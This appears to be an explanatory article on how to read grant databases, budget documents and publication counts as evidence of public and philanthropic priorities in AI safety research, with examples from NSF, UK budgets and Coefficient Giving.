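# Public funding as an indicator of research priorities in AI safety: how to read grant databases and publication trends

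## What grant records and publication counts measure

AI safety research aims to prevent unintended or harmful behaviour of artificial intelligence systems. No official data series shows whether a government, or researchers as a whole, are giving the field more or less attention, or which parts of it are gaining attention. People who want to know this often use two kinds of public data. Grant records list the projects a funder has agreed to pay for, usually with the recipient, dates, amount and a short abstract. Publication counts tally the papers on a subject in journals, conference proceedings and preprint archives.

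A grant record is evidence of a funder's decision, while a paper is evidence of completed work, whoever paid for it. Several years can pass between a grant decision and a resulting paper, and only some of the steps in between are public. Many of the examples below come from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research on AI, because it publishes more of its records online than most agencies.

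### From a budget line to a paper

A hypothetical university team wants to find out why a language model sometimes gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The team plans to trace which internal parts of the model produce the error and needs $600,000 over three years.

In the United States, public research funding starts with the president's budget request to Congress, which then decides what to appropriate. The request and the appropriation are both public, but neither is likely to mention a particular research team's subject. NSF's request for fiscal year 2027 lists artificial intelligence among its agency-wide investments but has no entry for AI safety. The *Exemptions* section of NSF's disclosure rules allows it to withhold proposed budget requests and the plans and priorities behind them, so an outsider normally cannot learn whether NSF staff asked for a safety programme that never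 reached the published request.

The next document in the chain is the solicitation, the funder's published call for proposals on a stated subject. It is often the first to mention a topic as narrow as interpretability. NSF keeps current and archived solicitations online.

The team then submits a proposal, reviewers assess it, and a programme officer recommends a decision. Almost all of this happens out of public view, since the same disclosure rules normally exempt reviewers' comments and proposals before award. If NSF declines the proposal, the team receives the reviews and an explanation, according to *Chapter IV* of NSF's proposal guide, but the public sees only a slightly larger total of declined proposals. If another funder funds the project first, NSF withdraws the proposal, and the research goes ahead without appearing among NSF's awards.

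The totals still help in interpreting award counts for a single subfield. NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals in fiscal 2025 and made 8,377 competitive awards, a ratio of about 19 percent. For fiscal 2024, NSF gave round figures of 40,000 proposals and 11,000 awards, or between 27 and 28 percent. The number of awards fell by almost a quarter, while the agency's appropriation fell by less than 3 percent, from $9.06 billion to $8.83 billion. The number of awards in any one subfield would probably have dropped between those two years even if NSF's interest in the subfield had not changed.

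The totals don't break down rejected proposals by detailed subject. Buck and Marcum (2025), in *Let Unfunded Grant Applications See the Light of Day*, complain that agencies almost never show what they choose not to fund, so outsiders can count the awards but not the applications. Suppose a funder makes 10 interpretability awards from 40 proposals in one year, and 15 awards from 100 proposals in the next. The award database shows growth of 50 percent, but the success rate has fallen from 25 to 15 percent because researchers moved into the subject faster than the funder increased its awards. Someone who saw only the awards couldn't distinguish this from a funder's growing enthusiasm.

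Voluntary disclosure still leaves many unfunded proposals unpublished. In 2021, the Dutch Research Council asked applicants to an open-science fund for permission to publish unfunded proposals, and 67 of 167 agreed to release at least part. Buck and Marcum suspect that people with hasty or recycled proposals are the least willing to take part in such schemes. If so, the released proposals would be better, on average, than unfunded proposals overall.

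If the imagined team wins a grant, its project enters the public record. NSF posts abstracts for all awards since 1989 and supplies copies of funded proposals on request, after removing personal and proprietary information. Abstracts are much easier to collect in bulk, so analysts tend to work from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an analysis of NSF's AI awards from fiscal 2018 to 2022, relied on titles and abstracts and warns that this method may miss aims found only in the full application.

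NSF may not commit all of a $600,000 university grant at once. An obligation is the amount an agency has legally committed to an award so far. If NSF commits $200,000 a year, the obligation is $200,000 after the first year and $600,000 after the third, even though the project has not grown. NSF publishes obligation amounts and award durations by fiscal year, but these figures do not show when the university spends the money.

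Public records show the least about the research itself. The team may find within months that its first method fails and turn to a different question, while the grant abstract still describes the original plan. Papers follow later, often with a funding acknowledgement that names the funder. NSF also tracks how many research products its grantees place in its public repository, an indicator in its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. In the imagined case, a budget request in early 2024 might lead to a solicitation that autumn, an award in mid-2025 and papers between 2026 and 2028. A count of papers from 2027 would partly reflect a budget from three years earlier. It would also include papers from company laboratories and from academics with no grant for the work.

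### Four meanings of "priority"

Calling AI safety a priority can mean that a funder talks about it, budgets for it or awards grants for it, or that researchers work on it. In the summer of 2026, AI Forge, a US programme that pays universities for AI research relevant to national security, had a very different standing on each of these four measures.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a programme on interpretability and robustness, among other subjects. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, turned this call into a list of research challenges in *AI Forge* (June 2026), an unusually explicit statement of government priorities. The paper argues that companies neglect these problems because they offer no immediate commercial return.

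AI Forge has a modest budget of $40 million, according to *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a Department of War statement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, so the budget would cover about 26 projects at the cap, before administrative costs. In late August 2026, the AI Forge website showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. An analyst using only an award database would have found nothing at that date. Even later searches could miss the funding, because universities receive it as subcontractors of Riverside Research and may not appear in a list of direct federal awards to universities.

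A government's stated priorities can also conflict with its proposed budget. The president's request for fiscal 2027 would cut NSF by 54 percent, to $3.9 billion. The Association of American Universities notes that the request includes substantial cuts to AI programmes even though the administration names AI as a priority. But a request is only a proposal. Congress rejected the NSF cuts proposed for fiscal 2026 and kept the agency's funding near the previous year's level, according to George Mason University's account of the budget process. Claims about what "the government" budgets should specify whether they refer to the president's request or the money Congress approved.

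Grant awards may also not follow stated priorities. The Federation of American Scientists describes a growing emphasis on trustworthy AI in national strategy documents, but it estimates that such work received roughly 10 to 15 percent of NSF's AI award money each year, with no clear trend. The strategies may have had little effect on funding decisions, or researchers may have kept submitting much the same mix of proposals. It is hard to say which without seeing the rejected applications.

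The broadest of the four senses is what researchers do, and papers are the usual evidence for it. A rise in safety papers can come from public grants, philanthropy, company hiring or scientists' own curiosity, so while it is good evidence that the work grew, it is weak evidence that any particular government wanted it to.

### Amounts and shares

Grant and publication figures are either absolute amounts, such as dollars or papers, or shares of a stated total. The two can move in opposite directions. If a funder's safety awards grow from $20 million to $30 million while all its AI awards grow from $200 million to $400 million, safety funding rises by 50 percent but its share falls from 10 to 7.5 percent. The amount is useful for estimating how many researchers the money can support, while the share gives a better indication of how the funder weighs safety against other AI research.

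Funders also rank differently by total AI funding than by AI's share of their research spending. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* compares 13 funding bodies and programmes from eight countries and the European Commission. The European Union's programmes had recently become the largest source of AI research money, closely followed by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and NSF. In 2019, NSF, the UK Research Councils, the Dutch Research Council and Innovate UK devoted the largest shares of their research spending to AI, at between 10 and 15 percent each. NIH is not in this second group because its AI funding, though large, is part of a very large medical budget.

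A field's share of a budget can rise even when its funding is cut. Granted AI, a company that sells services to grant applicants, reports that the fiscal 2027 request would reduce NSF's basic AI research by 32 percent. The company's summary deserves some caution, but if it is right and NSF as a whole lost 54 percent, AI's share of NSF's budget would grow by nearly half (0.68/0.46 ≈ 1.48) even though AI researchers would have about a third less money.

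A share also depends on its denominator, and for AI even that total is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists compares about $20 million a year for dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes with nearly $800 million of NSF spending on AI, a share of 2.5 percent. NSF's *Super Intelligence*, a page whose title follows a September 2026 order to adopt that term, puts the agency's investment at over $700 million a year. A table in NSF's budget documents lists AI totals of $635.65 million and $655.23 million and notes that the money may overlap with other topics. Dividing the same $20 million by the lowest of these figures gives 3.1 percent, so the apparent share rises by about a quarter with no increase in safety funding. The figures cover different years and probably define AI differently, so they need not contradict each other.

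The right denominator depends on the question. To learn whether a funder favours safety over other AI work, an analyst should divide its safety funding by its total AI awards. The $20 million is about 0.2 percent of NSF's whole budget of around $9 billion, but that share also compares safety with astronomy and polar stations. The denominator matters for paper counts too, since a share of all AI papers and a share of the papers accepted at one conference describe different populations.

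### AI safety, assurance and trustworthy AI

The numerator also has unclear boundaries, because three common labels cover overlapping work, and funders, researchers and analysts do not apply them consistently.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses "AI safety" mainly for technical research on identifying and avoiding unintended AI behaviour, which excludes legal and political studies, though it acknowledges that the term is fuzzy. "Trustworthy AI" is broader. The definition from the US standards agency NIST, which the Federation of American Scientists relied on most, includes safety, reliability, security, transparency, interpretability, privacy and fairness. "Assurance" is work that produces evidence, through testing, verification or structured argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

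The choice of definition affects whether a privacy project is counted. The Federation gives the example of an algorithm that lets a model learn the desired behaviour without using private data. This is trustworthy AI by NIST's definition but not AI safety as CSET uses the term, because its purpose is to protect people's data and the model may already have been behaving as intended. A funder that moved money from robustness to privacy could report steady support for trustworthy AI while its support for safety fell.

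Assurance overlaps with both of the other labels. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, a program that invites proposals for AI that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, so that logical proofs can help verify the result. Such a project plainly belongs to assurance, and many analysts would also count it as safety, but its abstract might cover only verification and proofs. The imagined language-model project counts as AI safety, but it would become assurance only if the team used its findings as evidence that a particular system was fit for a particular use.

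Analysts also divide AI safety into subfields, which they count separately. The main ones are these:

- *Interpretability* seeks to make the workings and decisions of AI systems understandable to people.
- *Robustness* deals with systems that usually perform well but fail under deliberate attack or in unfamiliar conditions.
- *Alignment training* develops ways to train models to pursue what people intend. It includes reward learning, in which a model learns what its objective should be instead of receiving a fixed one.
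- *Red-teaming* is the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, so that its developers can find weaknesses before others exploit them.
- *Scalable oversight* looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too extensive or too difficult for people to check unaided.
- *Dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help someone do severe harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or attacking computer networks.

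Many projects fit more than one of these categories, and funders apply the category names broadly. CSET describes interpretability as the study of a model's inner workings. DARPA also uses the term for methods that diagnose failures without access to a model's internals, and for the evaluation of AI systems that make scientific discoveries. An analyst who relied on DARPA's label would therefore count more interpretability work than one who applied CSET's description to the same projects.

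## Choosing government records: what each database holds and omits

Agencies publish grant records mainly to show the public where money went, and each database covers only certain funders and certain kinds of payment. The gaps can be large. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) counted 19,459 US federal AI grants with start dates between January 2017 and May 2023. Only about 8,800 came from NSF, so a search of only NSF's database would have missed more than half.

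### Four sources for US grants

The table compares four places to look for US grants. USAspending and Grants.gov are government websites. Dimensions is a commercial database that combines records from many funders.

| Source | What one record describes | Main contents | Coverage | What a search for AI safety can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF award database | An award, once NSF has made it | Title, year, directorate and division, abstract, sometimes resulting papers | NSF awards since 1970 | Other agencies' awards; aims that the abstract leaves out |
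| USAspending | A transaction on an award, once an agency has committed money | Recipient, amount, programme code, short description | Spending across the federal government | Projects with vague or very short descriptions |
| Grants.gov | A call for proposals, before any award | Summary, limits on award size, sometimes the full notice | 38 federal grantmaking bodies, with uneven full text | Who won, how much they received and what they did |
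| Dimensions | A grant, once the company has collected the funder's record | Funder, recipient, start date, amount, title, description, research field | Grants listed on many public websites | Contracts and in-house work; safety as distinct from other AI research |

NSF's main advantage is the abstract, which gives an analyst enough text to judge what a project is about. Users can search the awards on a web page, query them from a program or download them all. *NSF-Scify* (Rao, You and colleagues, 2025) extracted scientific claims from the abstracts, starting with a download of more than half a million awards from 1970 to September 2024. The software could parse 412,155 of them, so at least a sixth were lost before the analysis began. Anyone repeating the exercise should check which years the lost awards come from, because losses concentrated in the early years would look like growth in the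 number of awards.

The database is much less complete on results. NSF has added papers to award records mostly since 2014, and Rao and colleagues found linked papers for only 18.4 percent of about 16,000 materials-science awards. Older awards lower that figure, but the links are still too sparse to show what a set of grants produced. NSF also has trouble analyzing results. Its *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy*, which lists the agency's own uses of AI, describes data from grantees' progress reports as scattered across formats and locations and inaccessible for analysis.

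The same list includes a tool that sorts proposals into budget areas, with separate categories for "AI" and "Trustworthy AI". The tool is a language model trained on proposals that NSF's computing directorate had already tagged. It estimates the probability that a proposal belongs to each area, and staff can then set a cut-off. As of December 2025, NSF listed the tool as not yet deployed. Even so, an analyst who classifies public abstracts may be trying to reproduce tags that NSF has already assigned internally, and the two classifications can disagree.

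Filtering by NSF directorate can also mislead if the agency reorganises. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes closing the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences and moving continuing grants that fit the administration's priorities to other parts of the agency. If that happens, research on how people interact with AI could move from one directorate's count to another's without any change in the work.

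USAspending has far wider coverage, because federal law requires agencies to make their grant spending searchable on a single site. But its descriptions are short. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) describes a US housing department programme that paid for crime prevention in public housing. Some local officials spent the money on security cameras with facial recognition and used them on their own tenants. The department's spending records mention neither cameras nor facial recognition. Auditors found the Department of Homeland Security's entries unintelligible because they contained so much jargon and shorthand. A keyword search for interpretability would miss a project that USAspending described only as "computer science research".

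Dimensions combines grant records from different agencies, which saves researchers from doing it themselves. Its owner, Digital Science, collects grants from public sites, identifies the funders and recipients, and assigns each grant to a research field. It also covers military agencies. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that the Navy made about 2,300 AI grants, more than the National Institutes of Health, and that AI accounted for 28 percent of the Navy's grants, compared with 13 percent of NSF's and more than 30 percent of DARPA's.

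None of these figures separates AI safety from other AI research. They rely on the label "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", which Digital Science assigns with a proprietary tool. Schoeberl and Dohmen checked 200 random grants by hand and found the records mostly accurate. But AI made up about 8 percent of the 235,692 grants in their data, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 16 AI grants, too few to measure how accurate the AI label is.

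Funder names also need cleaning. In the raw data, NSF appeared as seven separate directorates, and the Department of Defense appeared as a funder although it makes no competitive grants itself. Schoeberl and Dohmen reduced 64 names to 45 agencies with help from experts. Their final list of federal funders still includes the American Institute for Cancer Research, which is a charity. That error would hardly affect a study of AI, but counting a philanthropic funder of AI safety as federal could distort a small total.

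A commercial database also has the faults of its sources. Bateyko and Levy point out that most companies selling these databases appear to draw on the same incomplete federal records, and that a company can't fill in a description an agency never wrote. Subscription fees and undisclosed sources make the results harder for others to replicate.

Britain's Gateway to Research database mainly covers projects funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. CORDIS covers the European Union's research programmes, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China publishes information on its own grants. None of these sources covers all public research funding in its country or region. A CORDIS search, for example, leaves out what France and Germany spend through their national agencies, so comparing its results with a US-wide total would make Europe look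 less active than it is.

### Calls for proposals as a second source

Award records show what a funder chose but not what it asked for. That is in the call for proposals, known at US agencies as a notice of funding opportunity (NOFO). The call comes out months before the awards and often runs to many pages, with goals, judging criteria and restrictions that the award record omits.

Bateyko and Levy made the first large study of Grants.gov notices. They collected the full text of 40,514 notices that non-defence agencies posted between 2009 and 2024, and searched it for 13 terms taken from federal AI guidance, including "machine learning", "foundation model" and "generative AI". They found 633 matching notices, then read the matches and removed irrelevant ones, such as a mention in a boilerplate appendix, which left 407.

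They then ran the same search on the short summaries of the notices on Grants.gov. Only 68 of the 407 summaries, or 17 percent, contained any of the terms. Some of the misses matter little, since 109 of the notices only suggest AI as one possible tool. The other 298 fund AI more directly, through research, tool-building, training or business partnerships. Even if all 68 matches were in that group, a search of the summaries would have missed 230 of the 298.

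For fiscal 2024, Bateyko and Levy searched all 31,508 USAspending transactions under the 55 programme codes attached to their AI notices. They found AI terms in records under 36 of the codes but not the other 19. The missing terms don't prove that the spending records are wrong because, as Bateyko and Levy acknowledge, the winners may not have used AI. Clerical errors also make the matching less reliable, since several notices may share one code or one notice may be filed under several. But a programme seems to have counted as a match if even one of its transactions contained an AI term, so the proportion of individual AI projects with recognisable descriptions could be much lower than 36 in 55.

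The notices can also help identify AI safety work that enters a grant as a condition, even when the project's subject is something else. In a 2018 notice, for example, the National Institute of Justice sought AI tools to combat human trafficking and required the winners to hand over prototypes for third-party auditing. The audit is a form of assurance, but an abstract about trafficking might never mention it. Such conditions were rare, and Bateyko and Levy found only nine notices with explicit limits or disclosure rules for AI. A few other notices offered funding for work directly on AI's dangers, including a 2024 State Department call on the risk that AI could help design chemical weapons or other harmful chemicals.

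Most of the 407 AI notices have nothing to do with safety. They also give an incomplete picture of AI research, because agencies can choose whether to upload the full text to Grants.gov. NSF and the National Institutes of Health are absent from the collection, probably because they publish notices on their own sites. An analyst interested in academic AI safety would have to add NSF's archive of solicitations. The search terms also omit older vocabulary such as "big data", so some of the growth after 2018 may come from agencies adopting new words.

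A notice is also a poor guide to amounts. It may set a minimum and maximum award, but the agency can receive weak proposals, make fewer awards than planned or cancel the competition. Adding up the maximum sums in a set of notices would therefore count money that has not yet been committed.

### Contracts, secret research and salaries

Governments also pay for research through contracts, which leave no grant record. A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, while a contract buys something for the government's own use. Research can fit either description, and Bateyko and Levy note that US agencies have some freedom to choose between the two and sometimes choose the wrong one. Two similar robustness projects might therefore appear in different datasets because one agency gave a grant and another signed a contract.

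Assurance work is especially likely to be funded through contracts rather than grants, since a government that wants evidence about a system can hire a company to produce it. For example, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £60 million for Britain's R&D Procurement Scheme, covering health and care, AI security, assurance and safe adoption, but does not break the sum down by subject. A search of UK research grants would miss all of this money, while counting the full £60 million would overstate safety funding.

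Agencies also fund much defence research through contracts, sometimes with an intermediary between the agency and the researcher, as in AI Forge. The defence grants in Dimensions therefore cover only the grant-funded part of military AI research.

Classified research may leave no public trace. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research brings universities together with the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Sims, writing in Security Matters magazine, reports initial government funding of £8.22 million. The universities may publish papers from this work, but outsiders can't tell how much more the intelligence agencies spend on their own similar research. Analysts should record such spending as unknown, because leaving it out without comment amounts to assuming it is zero.

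The most important gap in grant records for AI safety is research that governments do themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading AI models for dangerous capabilities and studies how to keep AI systems under human control. It reports £66 million in funding a year, more than 100 technical staff, and a total of just over £15 million in grants. Even if the institute had paid out all those grants in a single year, they would equal less than a quarter of its annual budget. An analyst who relied on grant records would miss the salaries of what may be one of the largest public teams in the field.

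Computing is harder to value. The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it lists separately from its £66 million budget, but it doesn't say how much machine time it uses. If the budget excludes this computing, it understates what the state puts into the institute's research, perhaps by a lot, since experiments on large models need a great deal of computing.

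A national search may also miss some of the institute's grants. AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks. A separate challenge fund was open to researchers and non-profit organisations worldwide (DSIT, 2025), so a search limited to British recipients would leave out part of Britain's spending. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts funding for the institute's Alignment Project at more than £27 million, but that total includes company money as well as public funds.

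Project databases also omit research paid for by core university funding. Many governments give universities general grants for salaries, buildings and doctoral training, without tying the money to a project. A lecturer on a permanent salary might spend a third of her time on interpretability and never apply for a grant. The state would then be paying for AI safety research that has no award, abstract or subject code. Countries differ in how much they rely on general grants, so project databases will understate safety work more in some than in others. Schoeberl and Dohmen leave block grants out of their US figures because such money supports broad research over a long period and nobody can assign it to a single topic.

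### Public budgets in late 2026

Budget announcements can fill some of these gaps, since they cover staff and contracts as well as grants, but they tend to use broad labels. Britain's autumn 2026 budget, for example, contains a clear increase for AI safety and a much larger sum under the heading of AI security.

On 24 October, a few days before the Budget, the government announced plans for an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget confirmed this sum. The 2025 Spending Review had already given the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury states no period for the new money, although it says that a £23 million award to the AI Economics Institute will last three years. Until the government publishes a schedule, nobody can say how much the AI Security Institute's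 yearly budget will rise.

techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry's trade association, puts the total for "AI security" at more than £415 million. Its main items are these:

| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Using AI to detect biological threats, and developing medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems and researching their risks |
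| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Using AI agents for cyber defence |

Only the institute's £120 million, or 29 percent of the total, goes mainly to research on the behaviour of AI systems. The other items mostly fund the use of AI to protect people from germs and hackers. Some of that work will help against dangers that AI makes worse, so a broad definition of AI safety might include part of it. Under CSET's narrower definition, the full £415 million would overstate the new safety money more than threefold.

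The Budget also gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. This work clearly concerns harmful AI behaviour, but the public descriptions don't show how much of it will be research. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Adding the full amount to the government's £165 million would make the initiative look more than twice as large, but the credits come from companies and are valued at prices those companies set.

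UKRI's AI funding is larger again, but even less specific. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. This total includes some work that UKRI will carry out for the science department, the parent department of the AI Security Institute, so adding UKRI's total to the department's could count the same money twice. The total also excludes AI research funded through UKRI's wider budget. It is best used as a rough denominator for AI research, and safety projects still have to be identified from individual awards.

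In the United States, the public figures provide more information about the agencies that might fund AI safety than about safety funding itself. Even NSF's recent totals are easy to get wrong. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that the agency's funding fell from $9.1 billion in fiscal 2025 to $8.8 billion in 2026. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, gives about $8.8 billion for both years. NSF's own budget figures agree with Liu's, and FedScoop's $9.1 billion matches the fiscal 2024 level. An analyst who used FedScoop's figure would report a cut of about 3 percent when funding was nearly flat.

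The 2027 request can also mislead. NSF asks for $4.86 billion, but $900 million of that is for an Antarctic research ship and falls under a separate form of budget authority. That total is 45 percent below $8.8 billion, but without the ship the request is 55 percent below. The AI entry also covers education and computing infrastructure, not only research.

Congress had not settled NSF's fiscal 2027 budget by mid-November, although the fiscal year had begun on 1 October. A House panel proposed $7 billion in April (Rock-Torcivia, *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*, 2026). The Senate draft proposed $8.8 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). It came out on 12 November, after a long delay and a month before the next funding deadline (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026).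 The Senate did not pass the fiscal 2026 bill until 15 January (Eos, *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills*, 2026). Such delays can push awards towards the end of a fiscal year, so a database searched in spring may show a slump that has disappeared by autumn.

Earmarks, which are sums that legislators reserve for particular projects, often in their own districts, can distort an agency's budget total. The standards agency NIST, whose AI safety research grants drew criticism from members of Congress in 2023, has a 2026 budget of $1.85 billion, of which $662 million is earmarked. The House panel proposed $1.3 billion for 2027, including $275 million in earmarks. That would cut the total by 30 percent, but the money left after earmarks by about 14 percent, from $1.19 billion to $1.03 billion. The 14 percent figure is the better guide to what would happen to NIST's own research.

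Large AI programmes can also have little to do with safety. The US Department of Energy is offering $293 million under the Genesis Mission, which invites universities, companies and national laboratories to apply AI to problems in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology. Its larger awards run from $6 million to $15 million over three years. Each is worth as much as 10 to 25 university projects of $600,000, so mistaking one for a safety project could badly inflate a total. The programme belongs in the denominator, total public AI spending, and an individual award counts as safety funding only if it turns out to study safety.

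### Matching the source to the question

The best source is the one closest to the decision being studied. NSF's award database includes abstracts, so it is the best place to find out what subjects NSF funds. The full text of an agency's calls for proposals is better for finding out what the agency is asking researchers to do, and it will show a new interest months before any award. To compare agencies, an analyst should use Dimensions or USAspending, then check the original records for every award large enough to change the result. Government laboratories and institutes rarely appear in any of these sources, so their budgets and staff numbers have to come from their own publications.

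A national total needs several sources, and the order in which an analyst combines them matters. For Britain, an analyst would naturally start with the AI Security Institute's annual budget of £66 million, since it is the largest public sum devoted mainly to AI safety. The analyst would then check whether that budget already includes the institute's grants before adding any that are recorded elsewhere. UKRI safety awards would come next, followed by contracts for assurance work, each with a note of the period it covers. Intelligence research and university salaries would be listed as unknown amounts, so the published total would be a minimum.

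## Finding the money that government records leave out

Philanthropies and AI companies pay for much of the research on AI safety, so government figures show only part of the funding. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training researchers and supporting new organisations). That is more than three times the combined total of the AI Security Institute's £66 million a year and the roughly $20 million a year NSF spends on dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes.

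NSF can make fewer awards on a subject without losing interest in it, even as research on the subject grows. Suppose NSF's interpretability awards fall from 20 to 15 a year while a philanthropy begins funding 30 university projects a year on the same subject. Researchers may have stopped applying to NSF. Faster decisions alone could draw them away. Coefficient Giving, for example, took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. NSF staff might also decide that a subject with so much private support needs less public money.

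Public totals can also include private money. NSF's $20 million AI safety programme of 2023 and 2024 included $5 million from Open Philanthropy, so a quarter of what looks like government spending came from a private donor.

### Coefficient Giving's grant lists

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It publishes a list of grants for each of its funds. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the lists include the vast majority of grants, usually within a few months of the decision. The organisation leaves out a few grants because publishing them could endanger the recipient or hamper work in a sensitive political setting. It sometimes groups similar grants in one entry, and it may list contracts that resemble grants, so the number of entries only roughly indicates the number of projects.

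Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a platform for funding charitable projects, adds up these grant lists. Its 2025 total for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund is 189 grants worth $324.3 million. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, which is $26.7 million more, even though the fund presumably pays for policy work as well.

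Missing grants may not explain the whole gap. A second list, for the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund, shows 43 grants worth $85.0 million in 2025 and may include some of the fieldbuilding grants. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* describes an older grant to a hub that supports people working on AI safety, but the grant was filed under capacity building for catastrophic risks. The two lists total $409.3 million, which is Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025. That figure could be too high if the second list includes grants that have little to do with AI.

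The lists are much less complete for 2026. By 1 November the transformative AI fund listed 75 grants for the year, worth $240.6 million, but Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million in August alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year. Manifund found three large grants missing, together worth about as much as all 75 on the list: $160 million for Resolution, a new non-profit that studies alignment; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory; and the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute.

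Coefficient Giving sometimes waits for a recipient to announce a grant, but that can't explain why the largest one was still missing on 1 November. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) had reported the announcement on 10 July. An analyst who compared the fund's totals on 1 November would have seen a fall of about a quarter since 2025, although commitments were on course to almost triple in 2026. When the Resolution grant does appear, it will need a note that $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, as Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains.

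Incomplete records have distorted at least one published trend. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written in October 2024, sorted Open Philanthropy's grants by subject, mostly from their names. It found $28 million for technical AI safety so far that year, with 68 percent going to evaluations and benchmarks. It projected that everything else would receive $10.8 million by December, down 83 percent from $62.1 million in 2022.

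The following March, Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reported roughly $50 million in 2024 commitments to technical safety research and roughly $25 million in spending on benchmarks for AI agents. If the second sum is part of the first, about $25 million was left for other work, more than twice the projection, and the fall since 2022 would be about 60 percent. The decline was probably real, since Open Philanthropy admitted that it had spent too slowly, but the October figures exaggerated it. Projecting to the end of the year accounts for the remaining months, but not for grants already made but not yet in the database.

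Coefficient Giving now reports a third figure for 2024, $168 million, which also counts security and fieldbuilding. Under this broader definition, funding slightly more than doubled to $351 million in 2025. Comparing the 2025 total with the $50 million figure for 2024 would suggest sevenfold growth.

Open Philanthropy's database also generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, although they supplied about 15 percent of the funds it raised or directed in 2024. The organisation warned that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, puts these donors' contribution at over $200 million in 2025, out of more than $1 billion. Both figures cover every cause the organisation supports, including global health, so they don't justify adding a fifth to its recorded AI grants. The publishing policy for the newer lists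 doesn't mention how they treat such donors.

Until mid-2025 the organisation wrote a page on most grants that briefly summarised the recipient's work. It has since stopped, which makes it harder for analysts to sort the grants into subfields, for example to tell an interpretability grant from a robustness grant. An apparent change in the mix of subfields after mid-2025 may therefore come from poorer descriptions.

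Totals for past years also change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR fund's total for 2025 dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, probably because Coefficient Giving changed the dates or categories of some grants. Anyone using the lists should therefore save a dated copy.

### Trace and the other philanthropic funders

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database that combines the records of many AI safety funders. *Announcing Trace* gives its size at launch as $2.8 billion, over 4,500 grants and over 700 funders. By 1 November it had reached $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. The increase averages well over $1 million per added grant, compared with about $600,000 per grant at launch, so a few very large grants or lump sums probably account for much of it. Some of the additions may also belong to earlier years, so the database's growth doesn't measure growth in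 giving.

Manifund's Trace draws on funders' own lists, US tax filings, recipients' disclosures and older compilations. The UK's AI Security Institute is the only government body among its listed sources, so NSF, DARPA, UKRI and the European Union's research programmes are absent. Trace is therefore a useful supplement to public grant databases, but it is poorly suited to comparing public with private funding.

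AI assigns most of the tags that sort the grants by cause, and Manifund cautions that they may be inaccurate. The tags matter because the grants imported from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, include some for animal welfare and other causes. Before relying on a total for AI safety, an analyst should at least read the largest grants inside and just outside the category.

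For funders that don't report their donations, Trace includes rough estimates, marked as such. One such funder is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. Trace estimates that the fund has given $47 million since it began, but individual grants make up only 9 percent of that, or about $4 million. The remaining $43 million has no listed recipients or subjects. It can be counted in a total for the field, but a breakdown by subfield has to leave it out or show it as unclassified.

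Manifund's bulletin also estimates what each funder gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. The evidence for the larger figures varies a good deal:

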